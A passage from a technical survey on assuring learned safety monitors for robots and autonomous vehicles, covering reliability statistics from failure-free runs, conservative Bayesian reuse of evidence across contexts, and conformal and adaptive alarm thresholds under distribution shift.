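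A more basic problem is that a stored run reflects one particular series of disturbances (Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli, 2019, *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*). A drone may have cleared a wall only because a gust pushed it away. On a calm day, the same action from the same state can lead to a state that is neither stored nor safe.

Their remedy is to store the states the system reached and every other state it could have reached under any allowed disturbance. The disturbances must stay within a known bound, and the linear model must otherwise be correct. Treating the loss of grip in the rain as a disturbance has the same drawback as it did with the drone's payload, because the car would have to brake at 51 metres on dry days too.

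Planning against every disturbance also takes a lot of computation. If the worst disturbance at each step is one of four extremes, a ten-step plan has 4¹⁰ (about a million) combinations to check. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) therefore approximates the safe set by simulating runs with randomly drawn disturbances.

Another extension, presented by Vallon and Borrelli (2019) in *Task Decomposition for Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control*, changes the task. It splits a task into subtasks, such as the segments of a race track, and reuses the stored runs when the same segments appear in a new order. A run that was valid within a segment remains valid there, so the algorithm checks only the transitions between segments. Working backwards from the final segment, it searches from each stored state at the end of a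 segment for an action that leads into a stored run through the next one. If it finds none, it discards the run that ended in that state. If a complete chain of runs remains, the controller can finish the new track safely from any state in the chain. The proof assumes that the dynamics and constraints stay the same, so it does not cover a familiar segment whose road surface has changed.

The most recent version, *SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026), handles systems that are both nonlinear and random. It simulates many possible action sequences in parallel and penalises those that leave the track or end outside the safe set. A high fixed penalty made the simulated race car slow and a low one made it unsafe, so the controller tries many penalties at every step and picks the best-scoring plan that stays within the limits. If no plan does, it picks the one with the smallest violation.

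In simulation, the car completed 150 consecutive runs without a crash, while with the original method it never completed more than five. A one-fifth-scale car on a grass track started with a 52-second lap at 2 metres per second. It raised its average speed by 75% and remained safe, even though its model was not entirely accurate.

These results are good evidence that the method tolerates noise, but Zang and colleagues do not prove that the car will stay on the track. They use weighted averages of stored states for a nonlinear car, and the argument for linear systems does not apply there. Their penalties also discourage violations without ruling them out. Finally, they assume that the disturbance at each step is drawn independently from the same distribution. Rain violates this assumption because it reduces grip at every step of the lap.

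| Version | What may vary between runs | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | Only the controller's own choices | Start, dynamics, constraints and objective |
| Robust version for linear systems | Start, and disturbances within a known bound | Linear model, disturbance bound, constraints and objective |
| Reordered tasks | Order of the subtasks | The subtasks themselves, dynamics and constraints |
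| Stochastic version of 2026 | Random disturbances | Start, target, track limits and distribution of disturbances |

### How many failure-free runs support a claim

An assessor who cannot inspect a monitor's reasoning can still count its failures. Suppose the monitor fails with probability p on each run, independently of every other run. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the assessor needs a test that a worse monitor would pass at most 5% of the time:

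0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The claim therefore requires about 3,000 failure-free runs, in line with the 3/N rule for disturbance bounds. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this kind of confidence measures how severely the test challenges a bad system. It does not mean that the monitor has a 95% probability of being good.

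When failures are rare, it takes a very long record to show that a system is safe. In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. The RAND Corporation calculated that an automated car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

The calculation assumes that future runs have the same failure probability as past ones. For the earlier monitor that cannot distinguish black ice from wet asphalt, this assumption fails if ice is present on 0.2% of runs in October and 3% in January. If the monitor misses the danger on one icy run in five, its failure probability is 0.0004 in October and 0.006 in January. It has a 30% chance of completing 3,000 October runs without a failure, and the claim that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 would be true for October. Over 3,000 January runs,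 it would fail about 18 times.

The runs must also be independent, as must the flight readings used to check a disturbance bound. If the day's weather determines whether the monitor fails, 3,000 runs from 30 days support only the claim that fewer than about one day in ten is dangerous. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case even slight correlations can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

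Doubt about independence can even make a long failure-free record reduce confidence in the system. A perfect record may mean that the monitor is reliable, or that the vehicle has met a long stretch of easy conditions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the least confidence that an assessor with such doubts could justify. As failure-free decisions accumulated, this confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because the longest records fit the explanation of easy conditions too well. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) identifies an exception, using a nuclear reactor's protection system as its example. If the software may contain no faults at all, more failure-free tests cannot eventually undermine confidence in it. That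 possibility is much harder to defend for a neural network than for a short program that engineers can verify.

After a failure, developers usually fix the cause and may want to restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright that recommends keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix changed nothing. For a bound of 1 in 1,000, one failure raises the required total from about 3,000 runs to about 4,740. If the failure came on run 500, the monitor would need 4,240 more runs, compared with 3,000 if the count restarted. In this simple count, restarting requires more additional runs if the failure comes after about run 1,750, because it discards the earlier successes.

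### Proven in use

The safety standards IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles, accept "proven in use" arguments, which use a component's record of safe service as evidence that it is safe. US medical device regulation uses a related idea, "substantial equivalence" to an existing device.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) objects that these frameworks do not say how much an old record should count after a change. It argues that, in practice, assessors either reuse the whole record or discard it. Full reuse can produce overconfidence, and discarding everything wastes expensive evidence. Developers of learned monitors often face this choice, since retraining, a software update, a new city or a new season can each change the failure probability.

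### Counting a record without a full prior

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to give an old record partial weight. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. If the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor might state only that the failure probability is at most ε with probability θ. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. For a claim that the failure probability is at most p, the worst prior places the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a bad system is hardest to expose. After n failure-free runs, the confidence is at least

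θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

If p is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the failure rate is no higher than ε needs about 830 failure-free runs to be 95% confident that it is no higher than p. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs about 5,700, nearly twice as many as the standard calculation requires. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for fatal crashes. A car needs 69 million miles if the assessor strongly believes beforehand that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if that belief is weak.

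Almost all of the saving therefore comes from the prior belief, which needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this belief on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods if it contains no machine learning. This is reasonable for a car with a learned driver and a conventional monitor, but it does not help when the monitor itself is learned, unless a simpler safeguard backs it up.

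### Moving the record to a new context

Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that has tested its car in city A and wants to deploy it in city B. The assessor believes, with probability φ, that the car is no more likely to cause a death in B than in A. If φ is 100%, every mile in A counts fully as a mile in B, and the 69 million miles already driven are enough. The required extra driving in B grows quickly with doubt:

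| Belief that B is no worse than A | Extra fatality-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Driving more miles in A cannot remove the assessor's doubt about how A compares with B. The worst prior assigns that doubt to a case in which the car is almost perfect in A but slightly too dangerous in B. A spotless record in A fits this case. As the record grows, it rules out the cases in which the car is bad in both cities, so this case accounts for more of the remaining doubt. Zhao and colleagues call this effect "too good to be true".

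The 170 million miles in the last row are more than twice the 69 million that sufficed for A without any earlier record. This is because the assessor of A started out 90% confident that the car met its safety goal there, while the assessor of B has only the comparison with A. If the company has direct reasons to trust the car in B, it should include them in the assessment.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include such a belief for both contexts. In their numerical example, an unchanged car drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. They impose three constraints on the prior:

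- The probability of failure per driving scenario is at most 1 in 10,000 in winter, with probability 80%.
- The same holds in summer, also with probability 80%.
- Summer is no worse than winter, with probability 90%.

They justify the 90% by noting that the share of adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. They want to support the claim that the failure probability in summer is at most 1 in 1,000.

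They calculate that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in the claim is 84.4% with no winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because the assessor's beliefs, as well as the amount of driving, limit the gain.

The exact figures need caution because the short paper omits the proof, and the formula for a single context gives 82.7% for the case without a winter record, slightly below the paper's supposedly worst-case 84.4%. The direction of the result is more secure than its size. Even a 10% chance that the new context is worse than the old one makes most of the old record unusable.

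If the belief is wrong, the calculation can support a false claim. The share of adverse scenarios may fall while each one becomes more dangerous, for instance because low sun blinds the camera more completely than rain does. Suppose the car fails in 0.5% of adverse winter scenarios and 1.5% of adverse summer ones, and in no others. Its failure probability then rises from 0.0007 in winter to 0.00135 in summer, which is above the limit. It would still complete 200 summer scenarios without a failure about 76% of the time, and the assessor would then report nearly 90% confidence that it meets the limit.

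The method is conservative only relative to the beliefs the assessor puts in. Weather statistics can show how often it rains in each season, but the comparison also needs evidence of how the monitor performs in the conditions that have become more common. In the winter and summer example, that means testing the car in low sun before relying on the winter record.

### What the log leaves out

Even within one context, a record can contain too little detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a vehicle's safety monitor that either allows a proposed manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, but some logs record only that it was wrong.

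Someone also has to establish that the monitor was wrong. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, recordings can show whether danger followed. If it intervenes, the car brakes and the manoeuvre never happens, so a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. An assessor has to work out from the log what would have happened otherwise, including how other drivers would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that these judgements are correct.

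Missing failure types make no difference while the record is perfect. After a single failure, the difference can be huge. Salako and Muhammad compared how many further successes an assessor needs before returning to 95% confidence, starting from a 90% belief that the monitor is wrong in at most about one decision in 9 billion. If the log does not give the type of failure, the answer is finite and never exceeds roughly 9 billion further decisions for very long records. If the log does give the type, the answer depends on what the assessor can rule out:

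- An assessor who can argue that both types of failure have some minimum probability can recover confidence, but may need about a thousand times as many successes.
- An assessor who can set a minimum only for the two types together can never recover it.

The second result follows from another worst-case prior, under which the assessor cannot exclude the possibility that a good monitor would make one type of error but never the other. A single error of that other type in the log rules out this possibility, and no number of later successes can restore it.

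Ignoring whether failures were missed dangers or false alarms can make a supposedly cautious assessment too optimistic. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible mix of the two and using the lowest result. Their measure still adds the two types of error together, so a claim about missed dangers alone would need its own calculation. The distinction matters because missing a pedestrian has very different consequences from raising a false alarm.

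The choice of what to count also matters. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the log contains 50,000 decisions by a monitor. At ten decisions per second, this is less than an hour and a half of driving, and neighbouring decisions concern nearly the same scene. They accept that treating the decisions as independent is at best an approximation. They also restrict their results to periods between significant software updates or changes in the environment.

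### Expanding in stages

Collecting millions of miles of driving before deployment would already require putting vehicles on the road. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety from Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes deploying in stages. According to Salako and Muhammad's summary, each stage uses conservative Bayesian inference to set a lower bound on the probability of no failure over a limited future period. The first stages expose few people to the system, and safe operation in those stages justifies larger ones.

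A simple case shows why relying on past safe behaviour can work. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous faults but, if it does have them, knows nothing about its failure rate. Before any operation, the worst case is a 10% chance of failure almost immediately. After n failure-free runs, a very high failure rate is no longer plausible, and a very low one would probably not cause a failure soon. The chance of any failure during the next n runs is highest for a rate in between, and is at most 2.6%. If the next stage is a tenth as long as the record so far, the chance is at most 0.4%.

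The gradual approach limits the harm from an early mistake, but the first stage still carries the full 10% risk. That stage therefore needs other protection, such as a human driver ready to take over. The example also depends on a strong belief that the system has no dangerous faults, which is hard to justify for a learned monitor.

Expansion can break the assumption that future runs resemble past ones. Adding vehicles on the same streets mostly adds runs of the same kind, although a large fleet may alter the traffic. A hillier district, night service or a first winter brings conditions that the record does not cover. The company then faces the same problem as the car moving from city A to city B, and the earlier stages count fully as evidence of safety only if it is certain that the new conditions are no worse.

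## Setting the alarm threshold

Most learned monitors compute a score, and an engineer has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more dangers but causes more false alarms. The engineer can use past runs to set the threshold, and an assessor can also use them to judge the finished monitor.

### Ranking past runs

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past scores so that the error rate has a known limit. Suppose a robot arm packs boxes, and its monitor's score rises when the camera images look unlike those of normal work. The engineer wants false alarms in at most 5% of normal runs.

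1. The engineer records 99 normal runs that played no part in training the monitor. These are the calibration runs.
2. Each run gets one score, which is the highest value the monitor computed at any moment of the run.
3. The engineer sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of runs, α is the error target and the brackets mean rounding up. Here this is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.
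5. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds the threshold.

The next normal run then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. If it is the same kind of run as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks in the combined set, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five. This bound holds even for a bad monitor and, as Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, for any distribution of scores.

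A 5% target needs at least 19 calibration runs. With 18, the threshold would be the 19th smallest score, which does not exist, so the threshold is set to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task, so each task's threshold is the highest score in any of its runs.

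The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so the threshold from one particular set can give a higher rate. With 19 independent runs, there is a 14% chance that the true rate is above 10%. With 99 runs, the chance is about 2.5%. To be 95% confident that this particular threshold keeps the rate at or below 5%, the engineer should use the 98th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 95th.

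### Why a whole run counts as one observation

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement, but runs of a machine that is wearing out do not, because the latest run tends to have the highest score.

Scores from single time steps also violate the requirement, because neighbouring scores are nearly identical. The monitor can raise a false alarm at every step, so over a run of 200 steps, a false-alarm rate of 5% per step could mean a far higher rate per run.

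Taking the highest score from each run solves both problems. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proves the limit on false alarms for this method when the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, but describes it as conservative. A single threshold has to be high enough for the most unusual moment of a normal run, such as when a gripper touches an object, which makes it too lenient at calmer moments. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) therefore uses a threshold that varies during a run, calibrated on whole successful runs.

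Shorter pieces can serve as the unit if each comes from a different scene. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) consider snippets from many separate drives. Any single new snippet is exchangeable with these, even though it resembles the snippets immediately before and after it. The guarantee then covers each snippet separately, but errors may still cluster. Luo and colleagues think this matters little to one driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but it could matter to a company whose whole fleet misses dangers at once. They found no strong clustering in two sets of real driving data.

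### Which error the guarantee limits

The packing robot's threshold limits only false alarms, because every calibration run was normal. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) also use only normal runs to calibrate a monitor for a two-armed robot in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. Their false-alarm guarantee would hold even for a monitor that picked its scores at random. Such a monitor would raise an alarm in 5% of normal runs and 5% of dangerous ones, so it would miss 95% of dangers.

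To limit missed dangers, the engineer needs calibration runs that were dangerous. With 99 of them, the engineer can set the threshold at the fifth smallest score and have the monitor raise an alarm for any score at or above it. The monitor then misses a new dangerous run with a probability of at most 5%, but this threshold doesn't limit false alarms. If the fifth smallest dangerous score is lower than the 95th smallest normal one, no threshold gives both guarantees, and the engineer needs a score that separates the two kinds of run better.

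Luo and colleagues used unsafe cases to calibrate a system that predicts how nearby vehicles will move and warns the driver if one will come too close. They counted a case as unsafe if another vehicle came within a chosen distance, adjusted for the direction of travel, and such cases are much easier to collect than crashes. They recommend about 30 unsafe examples for a 5% limit on missed dangers, and most of their experiments used about 50. On real driving data, the share of missed dangers stayed within the limit, and in many set-ups fewer than 1% of safe cases caused a false alarm.

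They also prove that if a rule uses only the ranking of the scores, has T unsafe examples and must miss at most a share ε of dangers, it has to flag at least 1 − (T + 1)ε of the safe cases. With nine unsafe examples and a 5% target, it has to flag at least half of the safe cases.

Feldman and colleagues get their unsafe examples from people, who watch a small drone fly and stop any flight that looks unsafe. The monitor then warns when the drone's state is close to those where people stopped flights and far from those in safe flights. In one simulation, they used 25 unsafe flights and allowed the monitor to miss 20% of unsafe flights. The drone had crashed in 52% of its demonstration flights, so the guarantee allowed about 0.2 × 52%, or about 10%, of all flights to become unsafe without a warning. None of the 50 test flights with the monitor ended in a collision. The guarantee counts an alarm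 as successful even if it comes only at the state where a person would have stopped the flight, so people have to stop flights early enough for the drone to recover.

### What a shift costs

Coverage is the probability that a score falls on the correct side of the threshold. A shift between calibration and operation can lower coverage by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If this distance is 0.2, the guaranteed coverage drops from 95% to 75%. Correia and Louizos (2025) give a short proof in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*.

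The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose an engineer calibrates a car's monitor on dangerous runs so that it misses 5% of them. In winter, one dangerous run in five involves black ice, which the monitor always scores below the alarm threshold. The monitor now misses 5% of the other dangerous runs and all of those on ice, for a total of 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24% of dangerous runs.

Other shifts of the same size do no harm because they change only scores far from the threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) therefore uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities of scoring below a given value and is often much smaller than the total variation distance. Measuring either distance requires data from operation, and for missed dangers the data must include dangerous runs. Correia and Louizos add that exchangeability is hard to verify and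 that estimating the total variation distance from samples alone is impractical.

An engineer who knows which old runs resemble present conditions can give them more weight, such as by counting last week's runs more than last year's. Barber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* that the loss of coverage is then at most a weighted sum of total variation distances. However, weighting the runs this way leaves fewer of them with much influence on the threshold.

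Ward and colleagues name changing surroundings, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors as likely causes of a shift. The threshold itself can also cause one. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that changing robots' safety margins changes how they move, and therefore the distribution of future scores. An engineer who calibrates a filter on runs recorded without it will have this problem as soon as the filter starts to intervene.

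### Assuming a largest shift

Robust conformal prediction raises the threshold to allow for a shift of up to ε. If the shift is measured in total variation distance, the threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ε)⌉, counting from the smallest. With 99 runs, a 5% target and ε = 0.03, this is the 98th smallest score. If ε is at least α, as with a shift of 0.2 and a 5% target, no finite threshold works, however many runs the engineer records.

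*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that engineers calibrate in a simulator and then use in the real world. The monitor predicts a safety margin, such as an aircraft's height above a minimum. The score is the predicted margin minus the true one, so the conformal threshold C is an allowance for prediction error. The monitor confirms safety only if the predicted margin is greater than C.

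In one example, a simulated F-16 fighter had to stay at least 60 feet up. The 2,000 calibration flights were copies of one flight with random height errors added. These errors had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration flights and 3.5 feet in the test flights. The target was 80% coverage, and the assumed shift was 0.142. Over 50 repetitions, the robust method reached the target but the ordinary method did not.

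The researchers could estimate the shift from test flights, but they acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly in advance. The robust method therefore has the same weakness as a disturbance bound.

### Changing the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference needs no limit on the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target α in the ranking formula with a working value αₜ and update it after every prediction:

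αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Scores are again prediction errors, because a monitor that could learn only from missed dangers would need accidents to adjust its threshold. The table uses the same 99 calibration scores throughout, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.02:

| Step | αₜ | Allowance for error | Was the error larger? | Next αₜ |
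|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 95th smallest score | Yes | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 97th smallest score | Yes | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.012 | Highest score | Yes | −0.007 |
| 4 | −0.007 | Infinite | No | −0.006 |

When the allowance is infinite, the monitor raises an alarm regardless of what it predicts. In this example, it keeps doing so for 17 steps, until αₜ rises back to 0.01.

Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.019 and each success raises it by 0.001, so 19 successes balance one miss. This is why the long-run error rate approaches 5%. Because αₜ cannot fall below −γ, the number of misses in T steps is at most

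αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ

This guarantee holds however the environment changes. The second term is the number of extra misses the rule allows, which is 21 with a 10% target and γ = 0.005. Over 200 steps, the guarantee therefore allows 41 misses instead of 20. About 20 of them can occur in a row right after a change, and a car can crash during the first few.

A larger step size shortens such a run of misses but makes the threshold swing more. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* describes a variant that tries several step sizes at once and favours those that have recently worked best. But any such rule can respond to errors only after observing them.

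Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock prices. For one company, the fixed threshold failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed near its 90% target when they averaged over 500 trading days. Twenty misses in a row would lower such an average by only four percentage points. Such a run may be acceptable in a forecast of price swings, but not in a monitor that has to prevent a collision.

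The average error rate can also look right when the monitor is useless. If the allowance is infinite on 19 of every 20 steps and far too small on the remaining one, the error rate is exactly 5%, but the monitor raises an alarm almost all the time.

Feedback may also arrive too late. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that nobody can check a forecast of several steps until those steps have passed, and by then the information may no longer be useful. If a monitor wrongly predicts that the next five steps are safe, it may not receive the correction until the system crashes.

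### Adapting the predictor as well

A larger allowance compensates for bad predictions by triggering more alarms. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) also improves the predictions. Its monitor uses a car's last five states to predict its next five. It then takes the car's smallest predicted distance to any obstacle, subtracts the required minimum distance and the adaptive allowance, and raises an alarm if the result is negative.

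The monitor saves cases in which the prediction was badly wrong. An algorithm sorts them into groups of similar movements and trains a new predictor on each group. As the car drives, the monitor uses the predictor whose training cases best match the car's recent motion. This approach, called incremental learning, adds new knowledge without erasing the old. A single predictor retrained on the difficult corners of a course became worse on the straights.

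They ran two simulations. In one, a small car steered through a square of corridors 1.5 metres wide using 21 laser beams, and the shift either removed some beams or added noise to the measurements. In the other, a race car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track met up to five. The table gives the share of safety violations that each monitor detected, followed by the share of its alarms that were correct, under the most severe shifts:

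| Monitor | Five beams missing | Strongest noise | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Fixed conformal allowance | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Robust allowance | 45% / 87% | 63% / 87% | 77% / 71% |
| Adaptive allowance | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive allowance and incremental learning | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

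With five beams missing, the adaptive allowance detected no more violations than the fixed one, and almost all of the improvement came from the new predictors. The new predictors also raised alarms earlier, on average 4.75 steps ahead instead of 3.11, where the maximum was five. On the race track, the adaptive allowance already detected nearly every violation. Incremental learning made its alarms slightly more reliable, but about four in ten were still false.

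The experiment also shows how easily the robust method's assumption fails. With a 10% error target, the method can handle only shifts smaller than 0.1. Lin and colleagues estimated distances of 0.14 and 0.16 between the calibration scores and scores from ordinary driving, before they deliberately changed anything. With five other vehicles, the distance was 0.45.

In the reported results, the robust allowance covered only 36% to 52% of prediction errors, compared with 64% to 92% for the fixed allowance. This is puzzling because, with the same calibration scores, a robust allowance can never be smaller than the fixed one, so it should have covered at least as many errors. These figures are therefore weak evidence against the robust method.

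The adaptive guarantee held in the tests, but the settings used allow 21 extra misses, and no corridor run lasted more than 200 steps. The monitor also received the car's true position, the positions of all obstacles and an exact map, so the missing beams affected only the controller. On a real car, the same fault could affect the monitor too, and the allowance would then adapt to incorrectly measured errors.

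### Adapting to errors in the world model

A latent safety filter can check its predictions at every step, since a new camera image soon shows whether the last prediction was right. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the distance between the latent ẑ that the world model predicted and the latent z that the encoder computes from the new image. The adaptive rule turns recent distances into a radius q. The filter then searches for the least safe latent within that radius of its next prediction:

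V̄ = min { V(z) : ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max) }

V is the learned safety value. If V̄ is at or below the alarm threshold, the fallback takes over. When the world model predicts well, the search radius q is small and V̄ stays close to V. The limit q_max, set from calibration runs, keeps the search out of latents that match no real situation. The filter starts each run with q at q_max, so it is most cautious before it has observed any prediction errors.

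In a simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with three others, and all three let the car hit an obstacle:

- The original latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues does not adapt.
- An uncertainty-aware filter treats a situation as unsafe when several predictors disagree, but here they agreed on the same wrong prediction.
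- The filter that Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) present in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* adapts its alarm threshold when the safety value disagrees with its own training target. Both came from the same wrong world model, so the measured disagreement stayed at zero for several steps.

The distance between predicted and observed latents rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

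In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and completed about as many tasks as the others. The researchers then delayed the camera images or changed the length of the world model's time step. With these changes, the new filter completed the most tasks, but the uncertainty-aware filter had fewer failures. The uncertainty-aware filter often stopped the arm and left the task unfinished, which is safer than knocking over the vase.

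The task on a real robot arm was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed recorded throws, half successful and half failed, and let each filter intervene, for 480 runs under three conditions. When the images were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failed throws as the new one. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and the uncertainty-aware one both rescued many throws, and the other two rescued few. The new filter needed about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

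The theorem behind the filter guarantees much less than these results might suggest. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that the prediction error exceeds the search radius on no more than 45% + 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps in the run. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, that limit is 56%. The theorem limits errors in predicting latents, not failures, and Cao and Bansal make no formal claim of safety. It also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, but the filter can violate this assumption by making recovery movements that the calibration runs do not contain.

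The filter also relies on the encoder to keep the information that indicates danger. If the filter had used the encoder from Mootz and colleagues' simulation that dropped the cart's position, the measured error would have stayed at zero, and the search radius would have shrunk as the cart approached the end of the track.

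## Testing the monitor under conditions it was not trained on

Before deployment, testers can measure how a monitor performs at a new site or in a new season only if they keep some conditions out of the training data altogether.

### Holding out whole conditions

The usual way to test a learned model is to shuffle the data, train on 80% of it and test on the rest. With recordings from a moving machine, this puts near-copies of the same moment in both sets, so a monitor can score well on the test just by memorising scenes.

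For aircraft that land using cameras, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* puts all images of a runway in the same data split. The training data cover 22 runways, the validation data five others, and the test data another 79. The number of runways therefore limits what a test can show. A monitor that worked on all five validation runways could still fail on up to 45% of similar runways, at 95% confidence, even though those five supplied 1,458 images. If it worked on all 79 test runways, this limit would fall to about 4%.

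In other applications, the data held out for testing might come from one hospital, town or season, and the choice should match a change that the monitor will face. Holding out one town tests how the monitor handles a new town, but not how it handles winter if every recording was made in summer.

Testers can also set physical quantities outside the training range. Suppose a car's monitor was trained on friction coefficients from 0.5 to 0.9. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 23 metres to stop when the coefficient is 0.5, 29 at 0.4, 38 at 0.3 and 57 at 0.2. Each drop of 0.1 adds more distance than the one before, so a monitor that works at 0.4 may still fail at 0.2. Cao and Bansal's simulated slippery zone was a test like this.

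Testers have to keep the alarm threshold that the engineer set on familiar data. If they adjust it to suit the new condition, that condition is no longer held out.

### Which figures to report

Every test should report missed dangers and false alarms. The runway study calls these the residual hazard and the availability cost. It counts an image as dangerous if the runway detector misses the runway or marks it in the wrong place, and calls the share of dangerous images that the monitor catches the safety gain.

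Testers should also check warning time and count an alarm as a missed danger if it comes too late to act on. Sharifi and colleagues tie their forecasts to the minimum reaction time, the least time the system needs to respond. An average warning time can hide late alarms. If nine alarms come 3 seconds before a crash and one comes 0.2 seconds before it, the average is about 2.7 seconds, but a car that needs one second to respond will still crash once.

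Even a timely alarm may not prevent harm. The insulin monitor, for example, detected nearly every hazard but prevented only about half. Testers therefore need to run the whole system in the same situations with and without the monitor, and count failures, completed tasks and runs that time out. They can also compare the monitor with one that intervenes equally often but at random, because a robot that keeps stopping will have fewer accidents whatever the reason for its stops.

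### Training on deliberately degraded data

Developers can try to prepare a monitor for bad conditions by creating them artificially. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe such a method from the University of York. They built a monitor for a neural network that reads speed-limit signs:

1. They chose haze and blur as the conditions most likely to cause trouble.
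2. They applied each at five strengths, including zero, to 4,110 photographs. The 25 combinations gave 102,750 images.
3. They measured the sign reader's accuracy on each of the 25 sets.
4. They labelled a set "normal driving" if accuracy was at least 70%, "reduced speed" if it was between 40% and 70%, and "stop" if it was lower.
5. They trained a second neural network, the monitor, to predict this label from a single image.

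Haze, for example, replaces each pixel x with (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze and ε its strength.

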